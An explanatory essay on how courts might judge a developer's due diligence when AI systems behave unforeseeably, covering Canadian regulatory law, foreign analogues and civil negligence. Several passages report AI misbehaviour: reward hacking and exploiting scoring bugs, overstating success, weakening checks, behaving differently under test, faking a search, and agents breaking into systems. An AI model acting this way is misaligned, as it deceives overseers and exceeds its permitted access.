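# What counts as due diligence when AI systems behave in unforeseen ways

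## What due diligence is and why AI makes it hard to judge

Due diligence is the care that a reasonable person or business takes to avoid causing harm or breaking a rule. Under some legal rules, defendants who prove they took that care are excused even if they caused harm or broke a rule. AI makes this excuse hard to assess. Suppose a company trains an AI system to do office work, runs thousands of tests on it, finds nothing alarming and sells it. Three months later, a clinic asks the system to free up disk space. The system erases the only copy of some patient records, so a patient with a penicillin allergy is given penicillin. No test had shown the system doing anything like this. Should the testing excuse the company?

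The erasure was unforeseen behaviour, meaning conduct of an AI system that its developer neither intended nor predicted. That doesn't settle whether the developer is liable, because courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected harm of that general kind. A company can honestly fail to predict harm that it should have foreseen. The first step, though, is to work out which liability rule governs the case, because under some rules the company's care makes no difference.

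### The rules a developer may face

In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused had a guilty mind, meaning that they acted intentionally or recklessly and either knew the relevant facts or deliberately avoided them. Carelessness is not enough. Nobody at the company meant the records to disappear, so a charge that requires a guilty mind would probably fail.

Legislators create regulatory offences to enforce standards in lawful activities, such as selling food or disposing of waste, and these offences usually require no proof of a guilty mind. A statute might, for example, make it an offence for a company to let an AI system destroy medical records. If this is an absolute-liability offence, the company is guilty once the destruction is proved, however careful it was. If it is a due-diligence offence, the company can avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable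 care, which is known as the due-diligence defence. The Supreme Court of Canada set out two forms of this defence in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a case about a city's refuse polluting a creek. The accused can show that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the event, or that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made its act innocent. Under the second form, the company might prove that it had good grounds for thinking a second copy of the records existed.

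In a civil case, the patient sues for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the patient normally has to prove that failure. Under liability without fault, the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the court on a point, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a negligence claim, the injured person normally carries it. In a due-diligence offence, the accused must prove that it took care, and the Canadian judges thought this fair because the accused is usually the only one who knows what it did to prevent the harm. The same is largely true of AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, notes that full information about how companies manage risk is not public and that harms are hard to trace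 to particular design choices. A patient with the burden of proof would have to argue about records that only the company holds.

"Strict liability" can be confusing because it has different meanings in two areas of law. In tort, the branch of civil law that covers negligence, it means liability without fault, so a defendant can be liable despite having taken care. In Canadian regulatory law, it means an offence for which due diligence is a complete defence. Some Canadian judges before 1978 also used "strict" and "absolute" as synonyms. A developer whose lawyer warns it of strict liability should ask which meaning applies, since that determines whether due diligence would be a defence.

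### Why models surprise their makers

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built by joining several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Most current models learn their behaviour from data rather than having it written out line by line. Developers first expose a model to enormous amounts of text and images, from which it picks up patterns. They then refine it, partly by rewarding outputs they like and penalising outputs they don't, and alternate training with testing until the results look right.

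An AI system's results can look right for the wrong reason. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane's draft article on AI and the law, retells the case of an image classifier that was remarkably good at recognising wolves. Researchers found that it was recognising snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. More tests with similar pictures would only have raised confidence in it.

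Rewards also cause trouble, because developers can only reward what they can measure. Reward hacking means reaching the score a task rewards without doing the task as intended. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group, recounts an old example in which a boat in a video game circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes newer models that exploited bugs in the scoring code of METR's tests. When METR's staff asked the same models about such strategies, the models disavowed them. In one METR comparison that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both before and after the testers added the instruction "Please do not cheat."

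Learned habits also spread beyond the setting that produced them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company eventually found that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", but the habit also grew in responses where the personality was switched off. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ones.

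Rane doubts that even a system's creators could say exactly what went wrong if, say, a self-driving car hit someone. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since OpenAI did find a cause in the goblin inquiry. But finding it took months, even though anyone could count instances of the quirk by searching for a word, and the next model had started training by then.

More effort only partly removes the limits of testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, for example, built impossible versions of common tests to measure cheating, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that some leading models cheated in most cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from inside OpenAI, lists three weaknesses of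 the usual evaluations. They cover too few uses, they lean towards prompts chosen for their difficulty, and models can often recognise them. An automated detector labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently when tested, and the test then doesn't measure how it behaves in real use.

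Even when test questions perfectly resemble real ones, there may be too few of them to reveal rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a released model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing it. If users then hold a billion conversations, the developer should expect about a hundred such failures. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence that very rare harms won't occur. But a failure after release doesn't by itself show that the developer was careless, since a reasonable amount of testing might well have missed it too.

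All of this is harder with agents, which are AI models set up to take actions with tools over many steps. For example, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop, where, as Rane recounts, it stocked a vending machine with tungsten cubes. NIST observes that an agent able to write and run code has many more unintended ways to reach a result. According to Williams and colleagues, a single agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. They say testers must choose between rebuilding the outside world inside a test, which may be infeasible, and running an untested agent on live systems, which risks causing the harm the test was meant to predict.

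*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use of a model trained for long tasks by the company's own staff revealed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations before partly restoring access.

No developer could promise to eliminate surprising behavior from an AI system, and few customers would want that. Rane notes that the departure from human habits that makes AI surprising also helped AlphaGo beat the human champion at Go.

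### Three kinds of surprise

"Nobody expected this" can mean quite different things, and they deserve different treatment from a court.

Sometimes a model has an ability that its developer did not know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Rogero gives a possible example from March 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes work out which published test it was taking and then find the answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen, so a short round of testing could easily have missed the ability. A developer has its best claim to be excused in such cases, provided it made a reasonable effort to look for new abilities.

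In other cases the developer knows the tendency and only the setting is new. Reward hacking is an obvious example, since developers have documented it in tests for years. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the evaluator Transluce, which found models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work; nearly 2% of the sessions were severe cases. After findings like that, a developer can hardly say that it had no warning, but it may still not know how often the behaviour will occur. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that the later GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

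The third possibility is that the model did nothing very remarkable and the system around it failed. That system includes safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It also includes monitoring, which means watching what a system does while it runs and reviewing its records afterwards. OpenAI, for instance, has AI models reread old conversations for signs that a user was becoming steadily more upset, even though nobody had complained. Some failures are mundane. NIST describes models that used their search tools to look up the answers to test questions because the evaluator had not blocked the site hosting many of those tests. Others are serious. In one of the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for over two months before a crash revealed it. Engineers have long known how to restrict access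 and read logs, so the novelty of AI is a poor excuse for failing to do either.

The clinic's lost records could belong under any of these headings. Perhaps nobody knew that the model could reach the archive that held the records. Perhaps the model had deleted files in earlier tests to finish a job faster, and the company assumed that customers would never give it the chance. Or perhaps the company let it delete anything without asking a human first. If more than one of these is true, the company needs an answer to each.

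### The questions in order

Rane argues that people who use AI systems cannot be expected to foresee what those systems will do, and that creators at least know to expect unexpected behavior. The argument has some merit, but a court that took it too far would find every harm foreseeable, and the excuse of unforeseeability would disappear. Judging diligence requires narrower questions, which are given in this order because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

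1. Which liability rule applies, and who has the burden of proof? Under an absolute-liability offence or liability without fault, care does not defeat the case, though the Supreme Court of Canada noted that a judge can still hear evidence of it when sentencing an offender.
2. Could a reasonable developer have foreseen harm of this general kind? An unknown ability, a known tendency and a badly built system will usually get different answers.
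3. Were the evaluations good enough before use? The test is what a reasonable developer would have looked for, and whether looking would probably have found it.
4. Did the safeguards fit the dangers that the developer knew about or should have known about, including the danger that its tests had missed something?
5. Did the monitoring pick up warning signs once the system was running, and what did the developer do about them, and how fast?

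## Regulatory offences and the due-diligence defence

The leading case on the due-diligence defence arose after the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company called Cherokee in November 1970 to dispose of its household refuse. Cherokee chose a site with freshwater springs that ran into a creek, buried the springs, and piled garbage on top until the mound came within twenty feet of the water. The mound polluted the creek. A court convicted Cherokee under a provincial water law, and prosecutors then charged the city too, although it had taken no part in the dumping.

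The law made it an offence to discharge polluting material into water, or to "cause" or "permit" the discharge, but did not specify whether a careful defendant was guilty. Four lower courts in turn acquitted the city, convicted it, quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. At the time, judges often assumed that such an offence either required a guilty mind or allowed no defence at all. The Supreme Court of Canada disliked both options because prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a company meant to pollute, and convicting a blameless one offended a basic principle of punishment. It therefore recognised due-diligence offences as a class between the two. The court ordered a new trial because the city had not yet offered evidence of its care.

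The judgment also explains how to classify offences. Judges presume that a regulatory offence allows the defence. If the statute contains a word such as "knowingly" or "wilfully", the prosecutor has to prove a guilty mind. Absolute liability applies only if the legislature has made clear that the act alone is enough for guilt. To decide whether it has, judges consider the overall regulatory scheme, the subject matter, the size of the penalty and the precision of the wording. A Canadian statute that simply forbade companies to let AI systems destroy medical records would probably allow the defence.

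The city could be liable even though it had hired a contractor, because liability depended on whether the defendant could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution happened. A householder who pays a rubbish collector probably has no such control, while a large corporation that hands its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced contractor probably does. On that reasoning, a developer that runs a model on its own servers and can shut it off is more exposed to liability than one whose model a customer has downloaded and altered.

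### The two branches

The accused can establish the defence by proving either a reasonable mistake of fact or reasonable care. *R. v. Hickey*, a speeding case that the Supreme Court of Canada discussed, is a simple example of a mistake of fact. The driver had trusted his speedometer, which a police officer's test showed was broken. One Ontario court set aside his conviction, but a higher court restored the conviction, only because it classed speeding as an absolute-liability offence.

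In *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence*, Keen, Manhas and Bouhid give the example of a reputable laboratory that sends a company the wrong test results, leading the company to believe it is doing no harm. They add that the defence often fails if the company knew the facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI, because most cases of unforeseen behaviour look more like wrong conclusions than laboratory mix-ups. If an outside evaluator mixed up two models and sent the developer a clean report on the wrong one, the developer made a mistake of fact. But if the report was accurate and the developer wrongly concluded from it that the model would never delete a customer's records, a court might well call that a bad inference, and the developer would then have to prove reasonable care.

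A mistake about the law doesn't count as due diligence either. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *La Souveraine c. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2013), an insurer had let its broker issue insurance certificates in Quebec without a licence because it believed the broker didn't need one. The insurer lost, even though the broker and its lawyers had given assurances that the arrangement was legal and the regulator had never replied to a letter in which the insurer explained it. Canadian law makes an exception for people who relied on reasonable but wrong advice from an appropriate official, but a regulator's silence doesn't count as advice. A developer that sends a regulator its testing plan and gets no reply therefore gains very little protection.

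To prove reasonable care, the accused must show that it took all reasonable steps to avoid "the particular event". There has been much argument about how specifically the accused had to foresee that event. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's test, a company must establish a proper system to prevent the offence and take reasonable steps to make sure the system works. The court looks at the diligence of the people who direct the company, so one engineer's conduct, whether careless or excellent, doesn't by itself decide whether the defence succeeds.

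The accused also doesn't have to prove exactly what caused the event, according to an Ontario ruling that Keen and colleagues cite. This helps AI developers, who may never work out why a model did what it did. Knowing the cause is still useful, because the company can then point to the steps it took to prevent it.

### Who has to prove what

In a due-diligence offence, the prosecutor must prove the prohibited act beyond a reasonable doubt. The accused must then prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that it took all reasonable care. Suppose the act is proved and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer took all reasonable steps. The judge must convict, even though there is surely a reasonable doubt about whether the developer was at fault.

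Wholesale Travel Group, a travel agency facing five counts of misleading advertising, argued that requiring the accused to prove due diligence violated the presumption of innocence, which Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms has guaranteed since 1982. It also argued that the law should not allow imprisonment without proof of guilty intent. In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the argument about intent, holding that negligence is enough fault for a regulatory offence.

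The court upheld the existing rule on the burden of proof by five to four. Two judges in the majority saw no breach of the presumption of innocence. The other three agreed that the rule allowed convictions despite a reasonable doubt, but thought it justified under section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights. vLex's case summary, *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore*, records the reasoning of these three. The dissenters would have accepted a lighter burden, under which the accused only has to point to some evidence of care and the prosecutor then has to disprove it.

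Keen and colleagues quote the main reasons for upholding the rule. Enforcement would become "virtually impossible" if prosecutors had to prove negligence beyond a reasonable doubt. Businesses that enter a licensed trade have chosen to accept its burdens, and the rules exist to protect vulnerable people. The enforcement argument applies well to AI because the developer holds most of the evidence. The licensing argument is weaker because most developers need no licence to build a model and so have not accepted strict terms in advance.

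The ruling still stands, and a witness told a parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that the court soon applied it to workplace safety and the sale of food with little further discussion. Imprisonment for due-diligence offences remains contentious. Libman, an Ontario judge, suggests in the *Ottawa Law Review* putting those that carry prison into a separate, aggravated category, which would help keep the others valid if the court ever changed its mind.

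### Passive defendants, directors and contractors

Keen and colleagues worry that judges second-guess a company's precautions more readily than its beliefs. If so, a company might do better to stay ignorant and plead mistake than to build a prevention system that a court will fault.

In *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that passivity is not diligence and that people must take action to find out what their obligations are. Louis Tétreault had driven with an expired licence because he misread the expiry date as a payment date and was waiting for a renewal notice. A company in the same appeal had let a vehicle's registration lapse after the licensing agency left the apartment number off its notice and the post office returned it. The Court overturned the lower courts' acquittals and convicted both, and the agency's mistake did not help the company. By the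 same logic, a developer that looks for dangerous behaviour only after a customer complains has not been diligent.

Leaving the matter to a better-informed colleague may not count as due diligence either. Mondaq's *Passive reliance on fellow director is insufficient for due diligence defence* describes a 2020 Quebec case in which a director focused on developing his company's technology and left securities law to a more experienced fellow director. He won at trial, but the Superior Court held that such passive reliance was not enough.

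*R. v. Bata Industries* (1992) gives directors more detailed guidance. An Ontario shoe factory had kept liquid waste outdoors in leaking drums, and the trial judge convicted the company because it had no proper system to prevent this. Stranz's *Case Comment* explains that the judge then asked whether the board had set up a system to prevent pollution, and whether the directors had made sure that officers reported on it periodically and reported serious breaches promptly. Directors could reasonably rely on reports from officers, consultants and lawyers, but they had to react immediately and personally once they learned that the system had failed.

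The judge acquitted the chairman, who had issued environmental instructions and was entitled to assume that local managers were following them. He convicted two executives who knew about the drums. As Stranz notes, a director has to check that people carry out an order as well as give it. The judge fined the two executives $12,000 each and forbade the company to pay the fines, but appeal judges later halved the fines and lifted the ban. Directors of an AI company can't be expected to rerun its evaluations themselves, but on this approach they would need regular reports of the results. A board that approved a safety policy and never asked about it again would be hard to excuse.

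In September 2015, the city of Greater Sudbury had hired Interpaving to repair a water main. An Interpaving employee reversing a road grader through an intersection struck and killed a pedestrian. The site had no fence and no signaller, which broke the safety regulations. The city argued that it was not legally an "employer" because Interpaving controlled the work. In *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), Justice Martin and three colleagues on the Supreme Court of Canada held that lack of control did not defeat the charge itself but could support a due-diligence defence.

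Four other judges disagreed with the result. A ninth judge had resigned before the decision, and OHS Canada explains that a tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place. Martin's reasons therefore lacked majority support, though later courts have used them. McCarthy Tétrault's *Due Diligence Delivered* lists the questions they raise: how much control the accused had, whether it delegated the work because it lacked the expertise, whether it checked beforehand that the contractor could follow safety law, and whether it monitored the contractor afterwards.

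Greater Sudbury had good answers to these questions. It had worked with Interpaving on more than 40 projects, according to Gowling WLG's *The risk equation in construction*, and it held progress meetings and dealt with complaints from the public. An Ontario court upheld the city's due-diligence defence in 2024, and the prosecution's last attempt to appeal failed in March 2025. As Littler points out, the 2024 court was only checking the trial judge's decision for serious errors, so the result doesn't mean these steps will always be enough.

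A clinic that buys an AI system could argue, much as the city did, that it lacked the expertise, chose an experienced supplier and monitored the results. The supplier will find this argument harder to use, because it is supposed to be the expert.

### The defence in other countries

Britain, Australia and the United States all have rules of this kind, but they differ over what excuses the accused and who has to prove it.

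| Rule | What the prosecutor proves first | What can excuse the accused | Who must persuade the court about the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian due-diligence offence | The prohibited act | A reasonable mistake of fact, or all reasonable steps | The accused |
| UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | A risk to workers or the public | Doing more was not reasonably practicable | The accused |
| UK failure to prevent bribery or fraud | Bribery or fraud by someone acting for the organisation | Adequate or reasonable prevention procedures | The accused |
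| Australian honest and reasonable mistake | The prohibited act | A reasonable belief in facts that would make the act innocent | Usually the prosecutor, once there is some evidence of the belief |
| US food and drug offences by executives | A violation that the executive had authority to prevent | The executive was powerless to prevent it | The prosecutor, once there is some evidence of powerlessness |

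Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, an employer can be guilty of exposing people to a risk even if nobody is hurt. The English Court of Appeal upheld the Act's reversed burden of proof in *R. v. Davies* (2002) for reasons much like the Canadian ones: employers choose to run their businesses, and they know best what they did about safety. The court also relied on the defendant not facing prison. Parliament has since made prison available for most offences under the Act, which raises the difficulty that troubles Libman.

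Britain's failure-to-prevent offences apply to companies that benefit from someone else's crime. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate policies. In 2018 a jury found its procedures inadequate and convicted it, even though it had discovered the bribes and reported them to the police.

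Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extends this approach to fraud. The offence has applied to large organisations since September 2025. An organisation has a defence if it had the fraud-prevention procedures that could reasonably be expected, or if it was unreasonable to expect any. The offence looks like a promising model for AI because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in charge knew about the fraud, but they must still prove that an employee, subsidiary or other person acting for the organisation committed it. If an AI sales agent deceives customers without any human intending it to, there may be no such person. One proposal would create a failure-to-prevent offence specifically for AI.

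The Australian rule goes back to *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941), a case about letting an unlicensed person drive. Justice Dixon wrote that an honest and reasonable belief in innocent facts is generally an excuse. The Supreme Court of Canada borrowed the idea, and in 1978 it understood Australian law to require the accused to prove the mistake. But in *He Kaw Teh v. The Queen* (1985), the High Court of Australia held that once there is some evidence of such a mistake, the prosecutor must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The developer with a 40% chance of having been reasonable would be convicted in Canada but would probably be acquitted under the Australian rule.

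Australia's federal Criminal Code treats companies less generously. A company that pleads mistake must prove that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. The person who made the mistake must also have considered whether the facts existed, so someone who never considered whether a model could reach the patient archive can't claim to have believed that it couldn't.

American law is harsher on executives who sell food and drugs. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought medicines and resold them under its own label, and some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, without requiring proof that he knew about the violations. It reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the risk on people with responsibility for a public danger, even innocent ones, because customers could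 not protect themselves.

*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had complained to him about one dirty warehouse in 1970 and found rodents in another the following year. A colleague assured him that local managers were dealing with it, but the inspectors found signs of rodents again when they returned in March 1972. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that executives have a duty to seek out violations and set up measures to prevent them. His fines came to $250. Park might have lost in Canada too, because he had received two warnings. The judge in *Bata* allowed directors to rely on reports but also expected them to step in personally once they knew the system had failed.

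### Should care be a defence at all?

Under absolute liability, it is no defence that the defendant could not have prevented the offence. Magrath (1994), in *Law Report*, describes an English company whose factory leaked a pollutant into a river through defective piping. The piping had been installed for the factory's previous owner, and the defect was hidden. The company was still guilty because it was operating the factory with that piping when the leak occurred.

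One argument for absolute liability is that companies may take precautions they would otherwise have skipped if no excuse will be accepted. The other is that it makes trials less expensive. A trial about diligence can turn into a dispute between experts, which is especially likely with AI. They might disagree about whether another million test conversations would have revealed the fault, or whether a different safeguard would have stopped it. Under absolute liability, the court only has to decide whether the system did the forbidden thing.

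The Supreme Court of Canada was not persuaded by the arguments for absolute liability. It found no evidence that absolute liability produced more care, and asked why a company already taking every reasonable precaution would take more if they could not prevent a conviction. It also noted that courts already hear evidence of diligence at sentencing, so they could hear it when deciding guilt. These replies are good but not decisive. A company can respond to absolute liability by selling fewer risky products, or by looking for precautions that nobody yet regards as standard. Arguing about the size of a fine at sentencing will also often take less time than arguing about guilt.

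The stronger objection is that absolute liability punishes defendants who took care. The Supreme Court of Canada pointed out that a conviction brings legal costs and disgrace even if the fine is small, and that the fines were no longer small. Fines of $20 or $25 had once been typical, but a second conviction under the water law in *Sault Ste. Marie* could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Canadian courts have since ruled out prison for absolute-liability offences. AI makes the objection more pressing, because even extensive testing can miss a rare failure. Absolute liability also risks discouraging honesty. If every recorded violation is a crime regardless of care, the developer that monitors its systems most closely will collect the most evidence against itself.

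A due-diligence offence can drift towards absolute liability if judges reason backwards from the harm. Keen and colleagues think this is happening in Canada. Their most striking example is the president of a small gold mine whose laboratory had stopped testing the mine's waste water because the bills were unpaid. The court accepted that he didn't know, but convicted him on 13 counts, partly because he lacked a "fool proof system". An appeal court later reversed that decision in part. Keen and colleagues are hardly neutral, since two of them defend companies for a living and the third works for Rio Tinto, whose own conviction the article criticises. Greater Sudbury's success also suggests that the defence can still succeed. But "fool proof" is an impossible standard for software that nobody fully understands, and a court that adopted it would in effect impose absolute liability.

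### When the offence requires intent

Many of the harms an AI agent might cause fall under ordinary criminal law, where diligence may never arise as an issue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is an example. Suppose a business asks an agent to find a competitor's latest prices. The price list is behind a login page, so the agent guesses a password, logs in and copies the list. An employee who did this deliberately would probably be guilty of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it.

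If a business asks an AI agent for prices and the agent breaks into a computer system to get them, it is hard to say who is guilty. The model is not a legal person, so prosecutors can't charge it. The business didn't ask for a break-in, and the developer didn't know about the request. American companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, but this normally requires an employee to have had a guilty mind, and here none did.

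The law's treatment of unexpected damage doesn't resolve cases where an AI agent's break-in is itself unexpected. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program designed to spread from computer to computer. It copied itself much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. A programmer can therefore be guilty of a computer crime even if the program causes damage he did not foresee. But Morris meant his program to enter computers without permission, whereas someone using an AI agent may not foresee that it will break in at all.

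A developer's carelessness probably could not stand in for intent. In 1986 Congress changed the required state of mind for unauthorised access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to avoid criminalising people who opened someone else's files by accident. A developer that knew its agents sometimes broke into computers, and sold them anyway, would face a greater risk of prosecution. Prosecutors might argue that it had deliberately avoided learning what would happen. Even then, knowing that break-ins occur falls short of intending a particular one. Victims who sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act face a similar problem, because they too must show that someone violated it.

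Intent can be hard to attribute to a company even when a human committed the act. The technical manager at one mill of St. Regis, an English paper manufacturer, falsified pollution records, and a jury convicted him of doing so deliberately. But in a 2011 judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal quashed the company's conviction because he was not senior enough for his intention to count as the company's.

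Regulatory offences can use words like "cause" and "permit", so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an AI system or its developer had a guilty mind. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that a defendant permits pollution by failing to prevent something it ought to have foreseen. A legislature could similarly make it an offence to permit an AI system to enter a computer without authorisation. The developer could still defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care.

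## Civil claims: negligence, defective products and liability without fault

Convicting the developer of a regulatory offence would do little for the patient who received penicillin. To get compensation, the patient would have to bring a civil claim. Depending on the rule, the patient might have to prove that the developer was careless, that its product was defective, or merely that a dangerous activity caused the injury. The rule also determines how much the developer's diligence would help its defence.

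| Rule | What the injured person must prove | What the developer's care can do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that the failure caused | Defeat the claim |
| Product liability | A defective product, and harm that the defect caused | Little directly, though good testing may help show that the design was sound |
| Vicarious liability | A wrongful act by someone working for the defendant, in the course of that work | Nothing |
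| Liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities | Harm resulting from the danger of the activity | Nothing, except perhaps to reduce punitive damages |

### Negligence

A negligence claim has four main requirements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care. The breach must have caused harm, and harm of that general kind must have been foreseeable.

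Duty is easy for the patient to establish, because people generally owe reasonable care to anyone their activities might foreseeably injure. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, observes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today.

The duty is much narrower when the claimant has lost only money or suffered only distress. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Under the usual American rules, the person who lost the place would probably have no negligence claim, however careless the developer had been. Ramakrishnan gives more serious examples, such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a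 customer, or a model that keeps breaking into a database and leaves the database's owner with a large bill for investigating the break-ins.

He wants courts to fill this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. There is some precedent in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for careless supervision because the bank knew or should have known that its employee might commit fraud. But courts would have to extend that reasoning to software, and until they do, many victims of AI agents will lose because they cannot show that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

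To decide whether there was a breach, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose that requiring human approval for large deletions would cost $100,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss. The precaution would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, so leaving it out looks negligent. But nobody may know whether the chance was 1% or a thousandth of that.

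Breach is also hard to prove when nobody can explain what the model did. An engineer can examine a car's failed brakes, but a model has no comparable part to inspect. The claimant therefore has to ask which tests people at the company ran, which warnings they saw and why they released the model anyway. A court can order the company to hand over its records, but the claimant still needs an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent evaluators used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

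Still, a court can find a developer careless without understanding the model's inner workings, just as it can judge a human driver without neuroscience. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. So the difficulty is mostly expense and uncertainty, which reduce what a claimant can get in a settlement and may deter some from suing at all.

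A Chinese case shows how a provider can avoid liability by meeting its duty of care. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions. According to Liang, the chatbot gave a wrong campus address, insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it wasn't, and invited the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. Sixth Tone reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the provider had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong.

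That seems a sensible result for a wrong address, but it would be a poor guide for an agent that can delete medical records. American courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugboat companies supplied radios. An AI developer could likewise be negligent even if it took the same precautions as all its competitors.

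A claimant who proves carelessness can still lose on causation, because they must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If the developer carelessly skipped a test that had a one-in-ten chance of revealing a rare failure, the claimant loses on the ordinary standard of proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, regards this as a major reason to abandon the negligence standard for advanced AI.

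Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning helps the patient, but a judge might still balk at a test with a 10% chance of success. The patient would have a stronger claim based on a missing safeguard than a missing test, since a rule requiring human approval would very probably have saved the records.

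Finally, the patient would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, though not the exact sequence of events that led to it.

### The proposed malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes making breach easier to prove when a model behaves outrageously, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Normally, a judge can throw out a negligence claim before it reaches the jury if the claimant has produced no evidence of carelessness. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction doctrine", the model's conduct would itself be enough evidence to reach the jury, which could find breach without expert testimony or an internal email. The claimant would still have to prove duty, causation and harm.

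The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually causes. An English court applied it in 1863 to a case in which a barrel of flour had fallen from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. American product law has a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A model could be said to malfunction if it does something that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, if it violates a clear expectation of safety, or if it goes against its developer's specific intentions. The choice matters in the clinic case because an employee who wiped the only copy of some records to free up space would probably be careless rather than criminal, so the first definition would not help the patient, but the other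 two might well.

Under the doctrine, a case against a developer that did everything right would still reach the jury. The developer could win by presenting its tests, safeguards and reasons for release, but it would have to pay for a trial that it might otherwise have avoided, before jurors who had just heard about a dreadful event.

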